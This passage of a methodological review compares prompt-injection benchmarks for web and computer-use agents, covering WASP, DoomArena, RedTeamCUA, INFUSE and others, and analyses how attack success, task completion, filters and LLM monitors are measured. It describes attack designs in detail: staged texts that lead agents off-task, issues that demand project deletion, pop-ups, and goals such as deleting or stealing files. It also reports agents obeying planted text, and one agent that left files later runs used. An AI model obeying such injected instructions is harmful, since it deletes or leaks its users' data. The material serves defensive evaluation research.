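On the long site, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 72 runs under the staged attack, and in 60 of them (83%) it also answered the user correctly. On the medium site, at depth 8, it did so in only 30 of 63 (48%). The paper attributes the lower share to the agent's own unreliability on the medium site, but that explanation doesn't fit the clean runs very well. In a single clean trial, the agent solved 22 of 24 GitLab tasks at depth 8 and 23 at depth 10, and with three clean trials it solved all 24 at both depths. Under the staged attack at depth 8, it solved only 11 with three trials.

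The hand-written attack succeeded less often but still caused a lot of damage. On the long site, 50 of 126 runs (40%) achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's, although the agent failed only 2 of 42 tasks in a single clean trial. Presumably many of these agents started the detour and then got lost or gave up. Counting only completed attacks would miss this harm to the user.

The four-way count doesn't include the shortest site, but the single-trial table shows that the agent completed all 24 user tasks under the hand-written attack on GitLab. Each of its seven hijacked runs must therefore have ended with a correct answer for the user.

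The staged attack also worked on other models. It achieved the attacker's goal in 50% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% with Kimi K2, and 92% with both GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B. The agent still completed the user's task in 46% of cases with Gemini, 79% with Kimi, 92% with GLM and 67% with Qwen. With 24 cases per model, the differences between models with neighbouring scores mean little.

### One trial or three

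Counting a case as a success if any of its three trials succeeds, as *WebTrap* often does, can raise the rates considerably. If every run had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the best-of-three rate would be

$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

For $p = 25\%$ this gives 58%. The staged attack in the file browser came close to that figure. It succeeded in 5 of 20 cases with one trial and in 11 of 20 with three (55%, 95% interval 34% to 74%).

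Best-of-three success rates for the attacker's goal and the user's task don't show how often the agent completed both in the same run. In a single trial of the hand-written attack on the 24 long GitLab cases, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 14 cases and the user's task in 10, so it is possible that no run did both. With three trials the counts rise to 16 and 22, so at least 14 cases must count as successes for both goals. Because the two successes in a case may come from different runs, this overlap is not strong evidence that the agent pursued the attacker's goal and then resumed the user's task.

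Best-of-three is a reasonable measure of the attacker's chances of success, because planted text can stay on a page while several agents visit it, and the attacker may need to hijack only one. It is much less suitable for measuring the user's chances, because a user normally makes a request only once.

### When a zero means a broken agent

*WebTrap* tested two versions of a filter that splits the agent's observations into segments and uses a language model to remove those it classifies as injections. One version filters every observation, and the other filters only those that fail an initial check. In the file browser, both versions reduced the staged attack's success rate to 0%, measured by either attacks started or attacks completed.

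Both filters also reduced the user's success rate to 0%. Under best-of-three scoring, this means the agent didn't complete a single user task in 60 runs with each filter. Without a filter, it completed 12 of 20 tasks under attack and all 20 when there was no attack. An agent that can't find the user's file probably can't find the attacker's either, so the 0% attack success rate isn't evidence that it can resist injected instructions.

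The web agent still worked with the same filters. On the long GitLab cases, with three trials, it completed 17 or 19 of 24 user tasks depending on the version, while the attack succeeded in 3 or 1. Perhaps the filters removed something from the folder listings that the file agent needed to navigate. Clean runs with the filters on would show whether they break the file agent even without an attack, but the paper reports filter results only under attack.

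Another defence repeated a reminder of the user's task at every step. It also prevented any attack from being completed in the file browser, but the agent still finished 9 of 20 user tasks with three trials. This result is better evidence of resistance because the agent could still complete some tasks. However, zero successful attacks in 20 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

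### Where the agent meets the text

*WebTrap* also tested its staged attack with one of the three texts removed. On the long GitLab cases, with three trials, the full attack succeeded in 22 of 24 cases. Success fell to 12 without the text at the start, 15 without the middle one and 6 without the one at the bridge. The three texts differ in wording and purpose as well as position, so the largest drop may be due to the bridge text's content rather than its position.

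Rashidi avoids this problem by using the same wording at every position. The study has 20 scenarios, such as looking up a calendar or summarising a file, and each has a planned sequence of three tools. The tools return simulated output. For injection depth $d$, the planted text goes into the output of the tool in position $d$. The attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(d) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\left[\tau_s \in \mathrm{args}(a_s^*)\right]$$

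Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of scenarios, and $\tau_s$ is a string that identifies the attacker's target in scenario $s$, such as an email address or a file path. The symbol $a_s^*$ stands for any call the agent makes to a tool with real consequences, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. The bracket equals 1 if the string appears in the arguments of such a call and 0 otherwise, so an agent that only mentions the string in its answer doesn't count as hijacked.

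With GPT-4o-mini and a limit of five turns, the success rate was 60% at depth 1, 20% at depth 2, 10% at depth 3 and 0% at depths 4 and 5. The 95% intervals run from 39% to 78% for depth 1, from 8% to 42% for depth 2 and from 3% to 30% for depth 3. For both zeros the upper limit is 16%. Rashidi then separates the failed attacks by whether the agent ever got to the planted text:

| Injection depth | Attack succeeded | Reached but not followed | Never reached | Followed once reached |
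|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

Most of the drop between depths 1 and 2 comes from agents that never saw the injected text. When asked about this week's meetings, for instance, the agent read the calendar and answered without opening the contact list, which contained the text. At depths 4 and 5, the design practically guarantees that agents miss the text, because no task needs more than three tools. Rashidi writes the overall rate as the chance of reaching the text times the chance of following it once reached, which at depth 2 is 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20.

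The values in the last column also fall with depth. Rashidi suggests that harmless output from earlier tools may give the agent a firmer sense of its task, but presents this as a hypothesis. Alternatively, tasks that reach a third tool may differ from those that end after one. The samples are tiny, and by Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 about 18% of the time.

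A difference in attack design may explain why this hypothesis appears to contradict *WebTrap*'s claim that agents become easier to hijack as they navigate deeper. *WebTrap*'s staged attack begins on the start page, where the agent is certain to see it, and then steers the agent towards the later texts, whereas nothing in Rashidi's scenarios leads the agent to the poisoned tool. An attacker who can plant text early and guide the agent onwards avoids most of the protection that a late position gave in Rashidi's test.

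For the same reason, Rashidi's practical advice seems too optimistic. Twelve of the 18 successes (67%) came at depth 1, so the paper recommends cleaning at least the first tool's output. But that share depends on each position having exactly 20 trials, and real attackers would move their text once they knew about the defence. The paper recognises this risk and also recommends cleaning the second output for tasks that read files, where the attack succeeded in 3 of 4 cases at depth 2.

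Claude Haiku 4.5 was never hijacked in 100 attacked runs. But at depth 1, it called no tools in 9 of 20 runs, so it never saw the planted text. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and didn't carry out the attacker's instruction. Only those 11 runs are evidence of resistance, and they are compatible with a true hijacking rate of up to about 26%. Rashidi warns that Haiku's zero rate might not hold in a task that required it to use tools.

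The paper also discloses two software errors. One produced five false successes, which Rashidi removed. The other prevented the planted text from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and depth. The results count these as cases where the agent never reached the text. With 20 scenarios per depth, even a few such cases could matter.

### Step limits

Rashidi repeated the GPT-4o-mini test with limits of three and seven turns. At depths 1, 2 and 3, the success rates were 60%, 20% and 10% with three turns, the same as with five. With seven turns they were 65%, 20% and 10%, a difference of one run. (An overview graphic in the paper gives 10% for depth 1 with three turns, which contradicts both the results table and the text.)

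The step limit made no difference because the runs were short. In one typical successful attack, the agent read the planted text and sent the attacker's email in two steps. A web agent that takes a detour needs many more steps. In *WebTrap*'s web tests of the staged attack, hijacked runs averaged 16.6 steps, compared with 9.9 for unaffected runs. The paper doesn't report a step limit for these runs, but a low one could have changed the results.

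For example, suppose the user's answer is ten clicks from the start, the bridge is seven clicks along that path, and the attacker's goal is four pages into the restricted region. An agent that makes no wrong turns completes the attacker's goal on click 11, returns to the travel site on click 15 and reaches the answer on click 18. With a limit of ten clicks, the tester would record neither goal. With a limit of 15, the same behaviour would look like an abandoned user task, and with 20 it would count as a detour with resumption. A study of path length should therefore set a limit long enough for the longest detour, or report how many runs reached the limit.

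A spending limit can have the same effect. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of 19 models, at 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking this as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short. A separate automatic check for traces of the attack, such as altered files, flagged 11.4% of the model's runs.

### Run length across 19 models

Nguyen and colleagues gave agents 40 tasks in isolated containers, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and paired the tasks with 56 attack scenarios. Of the 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 had no defence. A language model judged whether planted text had influenced the agent's actions. By this measure, the average success rate across models was 19.6%, and the highest was 41.9%, for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In a sample that over-represented difficult cases, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs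 that human annotators had labelled as compromised.

Models that took more steps on clean tasks tended to be easier to hijack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Using clean runs makes sense because an attack can itself lengthen a run, so attacked runs would show a correlation even if length had no effect on vulnerability. But with only 15 models, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about zero to 0.81.

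Once the researchers removed the differences between models, the correlation between clean-run length and attack success disappeared (about 0.00 across 21,532 runs). If longer tasks by themselves made an agent more vulnerable, some correlation should have remained. More likely, models that take many steps differ from the others in another way. For example, they may be more persistent and carry out more of whatever they read. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that longer runs cause more hijacking, and their design couldn't show it, because step limits also varied by task, from 20 to 60.

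The result doesn't refute the increase at depth 10 in *WebTrap*, because a task in *INFUSE* can be long when the software is hard to fix, which has little to do with how many pages an agent must cross. But the *WebTrap* increase comes from 42 cases per length, and a much larger dataset shows no sign that longer runs are generally riskier.

*INFUSE* supports the finding that an agent can serve both the attacker and the user. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and the judge considered it compromised in 26.3%. These rates add up to 120.6%, so in at least 20.6% of runs GPT-5 must have completed the task and been judged compromised. According to the paper, GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the requested work.

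The program that runs the agent also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own set-up and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 (22%) succeeded again. Part of that drop could be chance, because some attacks that had worked once might have failed on a second try even in the original set-up.

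## Tests on copies of real websites

Instead of a purpose-built graph, a test can use a working copy of a real website, where the agent encounters the menus, forms and clutter it would encounter in actual use. But the user's task and the attacker's goal are then on the same site, so testers can't detect a diversion by checking whether the agent crossed a bridge from one to the other.

### An attacker who can only post

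*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) hosts copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, filled with pages taken from the real sites. The attacker is an ordinary member who can open an issue (a report attached to a software project), write a forum post or add a comment, but can't change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments. In the main experiments, the attacker knows what the user has asked for, which few strangers would. When the attacker didn't know this, the share of cases in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet began working toward the attacker's goal fell from 50% to 32%.

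The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on the forum. They include deleting a project, adding an outsider as its owner and changing the email address on the user's account. The benchmark pairs each goal with two deliberately easy user tasks, which are commenting on an issue or giving it a thumbs-up on GitLab, and commenting on a post or upvoting it on the forum. This makes 24 scenarios on GitLab and 18 on the forum, the same numbers as *WebTrap* has at each path length.

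The researchers deliver each planted instruction in two ways, which doubles the total to 84 cases. In the plain version, the agent has to remember the instruction after leaving the page. The link version keeps the instruction visible on the next page, for agents that have no memory.

Labelling pages is not enough to separate permitted from forbidden behaviour on these sites. In one forum case, the user wants the agent to post a comment about a similar experience, and the attacker wants it to post an insulting comment. Both comments go through the same kind of form, so the tester has to define the forbidden outcome by what the agent did rather than which pages it visited. A log of visited pages would still help on GitLab, where many of the attacker's goals require settings pages that neither user task needs, but only because the benchmark has so few user tasks.

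### Deleting a project, from injection to check

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to delete the user's project. Before the run, the tester posts an issue and writes in it that the agent must delete the project before it can comment. Evtimov and colleagues point out that this claim makes no sense, but many agents still began to follow such instructions.

The tester then directs the agent to the issue and asks it to post a comment there. If the agent ignores the planted text, it writes the comment and stops. An agent that opens the project's settings to delete it has started pursuing the attacker's goal, but it still has to find the right control and get through any confirmation step. When the run ends, one program checks the site's final state against a rule for the attacker's goal, presumably by looking for the project, and another checks whether the user's comment is there.

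A run can't pass both checks for this goal, because deleting a GitLab project also removes its issues and the comments on them. Another of the 21 goals, making the user's profile public, leaves the issue untouched, so an agent could do that and still post the comment. How often agents serve both the attacker and the user therefore depends partly on which goals the designers chose.

Testers have to restore the project before the next run. If the reset fails, a later attack that tries to add an outsider to the same project can't succeed, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the agent resisted it. *WASP*'s scripts clean up after each run, but testers sometimes have to reset the sites by hand.

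The final check misses an agent that opened the settings and then turned back. To catch such cases, GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions and classifies the agent as compromised, not compromised or refusing outright. Confused clicks and visits to the homepage don't count as compromise. But one worked example in the judge's instructions labels an agent compromised because it believed a notice that a function had moved and clicked the link. Such an agent may still think it is doing the user's task and may not yet know what the attacker wants. So the intermediate rate shows how often planted text diverts an agent, not how often the agent is willing to do the harmful thing.

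### Agents that began but did not finish

In the May 2025 preprint, agents began pursuing the attacker's goal in 16% to 86% of cases and completed it in 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues repeat the 86% figure in the abstract of the version they published at NeurIPS later that year. The counts below are calculated from the preprint's rates over 84 cases, in tests without any added warning about injections. The models tested are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

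| Model | What it saw | Began attacker's goal | Completed it | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | current page as text | 29 (35%) | 2 (2%) | 75% |
| GPT-4o | current page as text | 27 (32%) | 1 (1%) | 82% |
| GPT-4o | current page as text and screenshot | 36 (43%) | 3 (4%) | 69% |
| o1 | page text, with up to 3 past observations | 72 (86%) | 14 (17%) | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | last 10 screenshots | 49 (58%) | 5 (6%) | 56% |
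| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | last 10 screenshots | 45 (54%) | 3 (4%) | 61% |

The models other than o1 completed too few attacks to be ranked. The o1 row shows that an agent can start on the attacker's goal and still complete the user's task. In the 84 cases, o1 began the attacker's goal in 72 and completed the user's task in 59, so it must have done both in at least 47 (56%).

Evtimov and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to "security through incompetence". In their view, the agents mostly failed because they couldn't carry out the attacker's goal, and better agents would complete more attacks. They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for all 21 goals under one user task. Its first action served the attacker in nearly half of the runs. After that it occasionally went back to the user's task, but it often clicked on irrelevant things while its reasoning was still about the attacker's goal.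 The comparison between models also supports this explanation. The best performer on ordinary WebArena tasks, o1, solved 21% of them and also completed the most attacks. GPT-4o-mini, run in the same kind of program as o1, began 45 attacks but completed none, and completed only 30% of the easy user tasks.

Part of the gap has another explanation, which appears when the plain and link versions are counted separately. Each had 42 cases.

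| Agent | Plain version: began | Plain version: completed | Link version: began | Link version: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with screenshot | 10 | 0 | 26 | 3 |
| o1 | 31 | 10 | 41 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 3 | 34 | 0 |

The program that ran GPT-4o kept no record of earlier pages. In the plain version, the agent lost the instruction as soon as it followed the text to another page, so a completion rate near zero was almost inevitable. In the preprint's step-by-step trace of one run, GPT-4o opened its profile page as directed, had no record of why it was there, and searched without success for the issue it was supposed to comment on.

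Claude worked from screenshots, which Evtimov and colleagues suggest may not have shown the full instruction in the link version. An agent that never reads the attacker's goal can't complete it, however competent it is. In the plain version, which o1 and Claude could both read and remember, o1 completed 10 of the 31 attacks it began and Claude completed 3 of 11. Most of these attacks still failed, so incompetence probably played a part, but a smaller one than the headline rates suggest.

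### Separating incompetence from resistance

The end-to-end rate is Rashidi's product of reaching the planted text and following it, with a third factor for finishing what the agent began:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{reached}) \times P(\text{began} \mid \text{reached}) \times P(\text{finished} \mid \text{began})$$

An agent's incompetence lowers the first and last factors, while its resistance to prompt injection mainly lowers the middle one. A tester who knows only the product of the three factors can't distinguish incompetence from resistance.

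One remedy is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request on a clean site. If the agent can delete a project in only two of ten attempts when the user asks, a 20% completion rate among diverted runs is not evidence that it resisted the attack. Evtimov and colleagues verified by hand that their goals were achievable, but this doesn't show that the agents could achieve them. The control is limited because a model may refuse some goals, such as posting an insult, no matter who asks.

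Another remedy is to start the agent directly at the planted text, as *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) does in most of its experiments. It connects a virtual Ubuntu computer to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The user asks the agent to look something up on one of these sites and then do something on the computer, such as install software. The text planted on the site is meant to make the agent delete local files, stop a system service or send private files to the attacker. The benchmark has 864 cases, which pair each of 9 user tasks with each of 24 attacker goals and vary both the detail of the user's request and the form of the planted text.

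With three tries per case, GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92% of cases and completed it in 66%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it in 64% and completed it in 43%. The gap between attempts and completions was widest for stealing files. No tested agent completed a theft when the planted text was on the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o attempted it in 88% of the forum cases and 73% of the file-sharing cases. Stealing a file means finding it, copying its contents and posting them somewhere, whereas deleting one may take a single command. The failures seem to reflect incompetence far more than resistance, so a more capable agent might well succeed.

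Liao and colleagues also ran 50 cases from the normal starting point and inspected every outcome by hand. Readers can use their categories to calculate the three factors for individual agents. Operator, an OpenAI agent, normally pauses for the user's approval before critical actions. In the version below, it always received approval, as it might from an inattentive user.

| Agent | Reached the text | Began after reaching it | Finished after beginning |
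|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 |
| Operator, always approved | 39 of 50 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same end-to-end rate, 50%, but for different reasons. The attack failed in 25 runs with each model. In 22 of its failed runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either never found the planted text or couldn't finish carrying out the text's instructions. Opus 4.6 always found the text, and in all 25 failed runs it identified the text as an attack and kept to the user's task. Operator falls between the two. It ignored the text in 16 of its 29 failed runs, which could mean that it recognised the danger or that it paid no attention.

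The 50 cases aren't typical, because the researchers chose those with the highest attack success across agents. This selection also distorts the comparison between starting points, because cases picked for high scores tend to score lower when repeated, even if nothing else changes. On these cases, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 100% of the time when it started at the planted text and 50% when it started from the beginning. New runs from both starting points would give a fairer estimate of how much the extra navigation matters.

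Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison on WebArena's shop, using the browser agent BrowserUse and attacks that induce a purchase. The attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs that started at the planted text and 70.8% of runs that started from the homepage. Based on the logs, they attribute the difference to runs that went wrong before the agent reached the text. They conclude that their measured rates are a lower bound for more capable agents. That holds only if those agents are no better at recognising attacks, and the Opus 4.6 result shows that a newer model can be both more capable and better at recognising them.

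### Attackers who buy advertisements

*WASP*'s limit on the attacker is realistic for a forum, but many websites also sell advertising space. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker buy that space. It is a layer of software that fits around an existing test environment and adds hostile content to what the agent sees. The tester specifies which component the attacker controls, which attack to use and what counts as success. The site, the user tasks and the programs that check them stay the same, so a tester can try the same attack on several sites.

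The tests used 114 forum tasks and 192 shopping tasks from WebArena. The planted text was in banners or pop-ups, where the agent could read it but a human visitor couldn't. On the forum, banners succeeded in 80.7% of tasks against GPT-4o and 60.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while pop-ups succeeded in 97.4% and 88.5%, respectively. On the shopping site, the rate for pop-ups against Claude fell to 42.7%, so the success rate on one site does not reliably predict the rate on another, even with the same attack and model.

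None of the forum runs completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task. WebArena's tasks are hard, and GPT-4o solved only 21.2% of them on clean pages and 11.4% (13 of 114) with banners present. But if solving the task had been independent of the attack succeeding, about ten of those 13 runs should also have included a successful attack. Perhaps a successful attack usually ended the run or left the agent somewhere it couldn't continue. In *WASP*, by contrast, o1 was diverted and still finished the user's task in most cases.

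Boisvert and colleagues also tested a defence in which a second copy of GPT-4o monitors the run and stops it on detecting an attack. With this defence, banner attacks on the forum never succeeded, but the agents didn't complete any user tasks under attack either. The *WebTrap* filters also reduced both attack success and task completion to zero in the file browser, but only the monitor has clean runs for comparison. GPT-4o solved 18.6% of the clean tasks with the monitor and 21.2% without it, so the monitor had little effect on ordinary work. The user tasks failed under attack because the monitor ended the whole run, so an attacker who can't steal anything could still use planted text to stop the agent from working.

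### Reasoning, persuasion and victims

Ying, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SecureWebArena*, give each run three separate yes-or-no scores to find the point at which an agent goes wrong. GPT-4o judges whether the agent's reasoning at the first step goes along with the attack. Human experts judge whether the agent took a dangerous action at any point, and site logs show whether the attacker got the intended result. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 85.5% of 200 sampled reasoning records.

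The benchmark has 330 cases on six sites, including a shop, GitLab and a copy of Wikipedia. Nine models each ran all of them, for a total of 2,970 runs. The cases cover six kinds of attack, two of which come from a malicious user, but only 30 cases involve instructions planted in the page's text. On those 30, the attacker got the intended result in 0% to 47% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-5's rate was 37%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 54%. Pop-ups succeeded far more often, in 77% to 100% of runs.

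Aguvis, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, went along with the planted instructions in its reasoning in 53% of cases, but the attacker never got the intended result. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the agent correcting itself during the run, and in some logs they saw agents recognise the danger and stop. But both figures would be the same if Aguvis had tried to obey and failed, as Evtimov and colleagues believe their agents did. Recording dangerous actions separately helps distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that tries and fails will often do something dangerous first. None of the three scores measures whether the user's task succeeded, so they can't show whether a model that looks safe was useful.

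*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares persuasion techniques in text planted on close copies of real websites. Across six models, the attacks succeeded in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to the interface or the context could double the success rate. The paper describes the weaknesses as psychologically driven, but such a large effect from interface changes suggests that a message's presentation can matter as much as its argument.

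The stakeholder benchmark by Wang and colleagues adds a label for who is harmed. A planted review that steers the agent towards one product may leave the user with an acceptable purchase while a competing seller loses the sale. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of harm to users, sellers or the shopping platform. In the 1,872 attacked runs that used text planted on the site, attacks on users succeeded about half the time and disrupted the user's task in about 19% of runs. Attacks on sellers succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the task in 35% to 39%. A test that looked only for failed user tasks would miss much of the harm to users, because the attack often succeeds while the agent still completes the task.

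Attacks succeed much more often when they closely resemble the user's request. BrowserUse bought the attacker's product in 71% of runs when it belonged to the category the user wanted and in 31% when it didn't. The 71% may overstate the attack's effect, however, because an agent might choose that product anyway. Wang and colleagues compared choices with and without an attack in a small experiment with three packs of Diet Pepsi. Agents chose the 15-pack 10% of the time with its normal picture and 77% of the time after the researchers added false promotional claims to the picture.

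Deciding whether a user's task has suffered is harder on a shopping site than on *WASP*'s GitLab, where a program can check for a comment. Wang and colleagues use GPT-5 as the judge, which also powers half of the agents they test. In a random half of the runs, its verdicts on attack success matched those of human annotators 91% of the time. That is good agreement, but the judge reads the same text that hijacked the agent, so it could be misled too.

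| Benchmark | Copied environment | Size | What the attacker controls | How the tester decides that an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | GitLab, forum | 84 cases | issues, posts, comments | rules applied to the final state |
| Boisvert and colleagues | forum, shop | 306 tasks | banners, pop-ups | a success test chosen for each attack |
| Liao and colleagues | forum, chat, file sharing, Ubuntu computer | 864 cases | posts, messages, shared files | a program for each case |
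| Ying and colleagues | six websites | 330 cases | page content and layout, or the user's request | site logs |
| Wang and colleagues | shop | 264 cases | reviews, ratings, sellers' text, or the user's request | GPT-5 as judge |

The attack rates in these studies can't be used to rank benchmarks or models because the test conditions differ. An attacker who can cover the page with a pop-up is much stronger than one who can only post comments, and Liao and colleagues count a case as a success if any of three runs succeeds.

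### What realism costs

Testing on a copied website brings problems unrelated to injection. In early *WASP* runs, the browser's offer to save a password distracted the Claude agents, so the researchers added instructions to dismiss it. These agents also had to open the browser, log in and type the starting address, while the other agents started logged in. The Claude agents often forgot the address and wandered the site until they ran out of actions. Some of the difference between the Claude and OpenAI results therefore probably comes from these extra steps rather than from how the models respond to planted text.

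Redundant content makes failures harder to explain. A working forum has search boxes, several routes to the same post, and thousands of pages unrelated to the task. An agent may find what the user wants without opening the page with the planted text, or it may get lost among irrelevant pages. Wrong turns are harder to count automatically than on the *WebTrap* graph, so someone usually has to read the logs, as Liao and colleagues did for their 50 cases. The copies also may not be fully convincing. *WARP*, a study of such benchmarks, found that models asked to classify runs from *WASP* and *DoomArena* identified more than half as tests.

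Resetting takes more work when the agent can also use a computer, because a hijacked agent may delete system files. Liao and colleagues restore the virtual computer from a snapshot, a saved copy of its entire state. They write the planted text directly into the websites' databases so that every run begins with the same text in the same place.

Isolation also has to cover everything the agent can reach. The virtual computer that Liao and colleagues adapted originally gave its browser unrestricted access to the live web, so they use self-hosted copies for the web part of each task. Some *WASP* goals require the agent to send data to the attacker, and the server that receives it is part of the test environment. Even with private copies, an agent that can open outside connections may follow an address to a real server, so testers need to block those connections and confirm that the block works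 before the first run with an attack.

These precautions limit what researchers can learn about the live web. Ying and colleagues tested three of their agents on the real Amazon and Wikipedia, but they couldn't control the content there, so they used only attacks contained in the user's own request. Their finding that agents remained vulnerable on live sites therefore applies to malicious users, not to text planted by strangers.

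## Generated websites that check the final state and whether harm was undone

The pages of the *WebTrap* graph never change, so an agent that "creates" a token there has no lasting effect to undo. Copies of real websites store the agent's changes, but testers have to host the copies and work out what happened from their databases. Generated websites are a compromise in which a designer lists the site's possible states and the actions that lead from one to another, and a coding model builds working pages from that description. Because the states are explicit, a program can check whether the agent changed a setting and whether it later changed it back.

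### Generating a site from a state machine

A finite-state machine consists of a set of states and rules for moving between them. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoWebWorld*, used such machines to produce training data for web agents, with no attacker involved. They define a state as

$$s = (p, \sigma)$$

where $p$ is the page and $\sigma$, the page's signature, is a list of variables such as the search text, the contents of a cart or the position of a switch. The *WebTrap* graph has only the equivalent of $p$. Security tests need the signature because an agent can do harm without leaving the page. A settings page has the same address before and after the agent makes a private profile public.

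Every action has a precondition and an effect. If $\sigma'$ is the signature after the effect, the next state is

$$s' = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the precondition fails} \\ (p, \sigma') & \text{if the action stays on the page} \\ (p', \mathrm{Init}(p') \oplus \mathrm{Carry}(\sigma')) & \text{if the action opens page } p' \end{cases}$$

When the agent opens a new page, the site loads that page's default values (Init) and overwrites them with the variables carried over from the previous page (Carry). Testers have to make sure that the site carries over every variable changed by a harmful action. Otherwise, a profile that the agent had made public could revert to private when the agent next opened the settings page, and the log would show a reversal that the agent never made.

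Suppose the dentist's website has three pages, called Home, Settings and Messages. A patient wants appointment reminders by text message, and the reminder switch works only after the patient has saved a phone number. Part of the state machine looks like this:

```
Home: no number, reminders off, profile private              START
├─ open Messages → Messages: no number, off, private
└─ open Settings → Settings: no number, off, private
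   ├─ make profile public → Settings: no number, off, public
   └─ save number → Settings: number saved, off, private
      ├─ make profile public → Settings: number saved, off, public
      └─ switch reminders on → Settings: number saved, on, private   GOAL
```

Breadth-first search examines every state one action from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. It skips states it has already seen, so going back to Home from Settings adds nothing. After three actions it reaches a state where reminders are on. No shorter solution exists, because the search has already examined every state closer to the start. The path becomes a user task with a known solution, and the condition "reminders are on" becomes the program that scores it. The path is the shortest when counted in the machine's actions, but one action can take several clicks. To save a number, the agent has to click the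 field, type the number and click Save.

Wu and colleagues automated the whole process. One language-model agent proposes the state machine, another checks it for problems such as unreachable goal pages, and a third revises it until it passes. A coding model then writes the site. The software replays each solution in a browser and discards those that fail, for example because a button is missing. This produced 29 sites and 11,663 working solutions, at about $0.04 per solution. Most of that money was spent on generating written reasoning for training agents, which a test doesn't need. Designing and building the sites cost about $109 in model fees, or less than $4 per site.

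The replay checks only the solutions that the search found. A hijacked agent leaves those solution paths, and pages elsewhere on the site may not behave as the state machine specifies.

It is also uncertain whether the generated sites are as hard as real ones. Wu and colleagues argue that they are, because two agents completed 20% and 16% of tasks on them, compared with about 26% each on live websites. But that test used only 25 tasks from two generated sites, so the 95% interval for the 20% figure runs from 9% to 39%. An agent can also fail because a generated site is awkward to use in ways that real sites aren't.

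### Three programs that score a run

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns nine of these sites, which imitate services such as GitHub, Slack, Walmart and YouTube, into a security benchmark called REEF. The user tasks come from breadth-first search. The benchmark adds 326 attacker goals, which are actions the site permits but the user didn't request. Of these, 108 involve browsing to a particular page, 70 publishing content, 55 completing a transaction, 51 changing account settings and 42 taking smaller actions. Combining the goals with user tasks and ways of delivering the attack gives 8,316 test cases.

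Three verifiers score each run from the site's recorded states, without a language model as judge:

- The user verifier checks whether the agent reached the user's goal during the run.
- The attacker verifier checks whether the agent reached the attacker's goal and whether that goal is still true at the end.
- The recovery verifier checks whether a harmful effect that appeared earlier is absent at the end.

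Let $m_t$ equal 1 if the attacker's goal is true at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the last step. The attacker verifier returns $m_T$. The recovery verifier returns 1 only if $m_T = 0$ and $m_t = 1$ at some earlier step. Adding the two results gives

$$m_T + (1 - m_T)\max_{t<T} m_t = \max_{t \le T} m_t$$

which is 1 if the attacker's goal was true at any point in the run. A tester who compares only the states before and after a run, as *AgentDojo*'s checks do, can't calculate this sum.

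The rules treat the user and the attacker differently. The user's goal only has to be true at some point, so an agent could post the comment that the user wanted, delete the whole project for the attacker, and get credit for both. For browsing goals, the agent must also end the run on the attacker's page, so an agent that visits the page and then resumes the user's task doesn't count as successfully attacked. *WebTrap* would count the same behaviour as a complete success for the attacker if the agent also answered the user correctly.

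### A clean start and a settled end

Before each run, Huang and colleagues clear the data stored in the browser, reload the site and require the attacker verifier to return false. Without that last check, a failed reset could leave the dentist's patient with a public profile from an earlier run, and the attacker verifier would record a successful attack even if the next agent ignored the planted text. If that agent happened to set the profile to private, the recovery verifier might record that it had undone harm, though it hadn't caused any.

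This check catches only leftovers that match the new attacker goal. A message left by an earlier run could pass the check and still influence the next agent. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent that left instructions and files, which later runs found and used.

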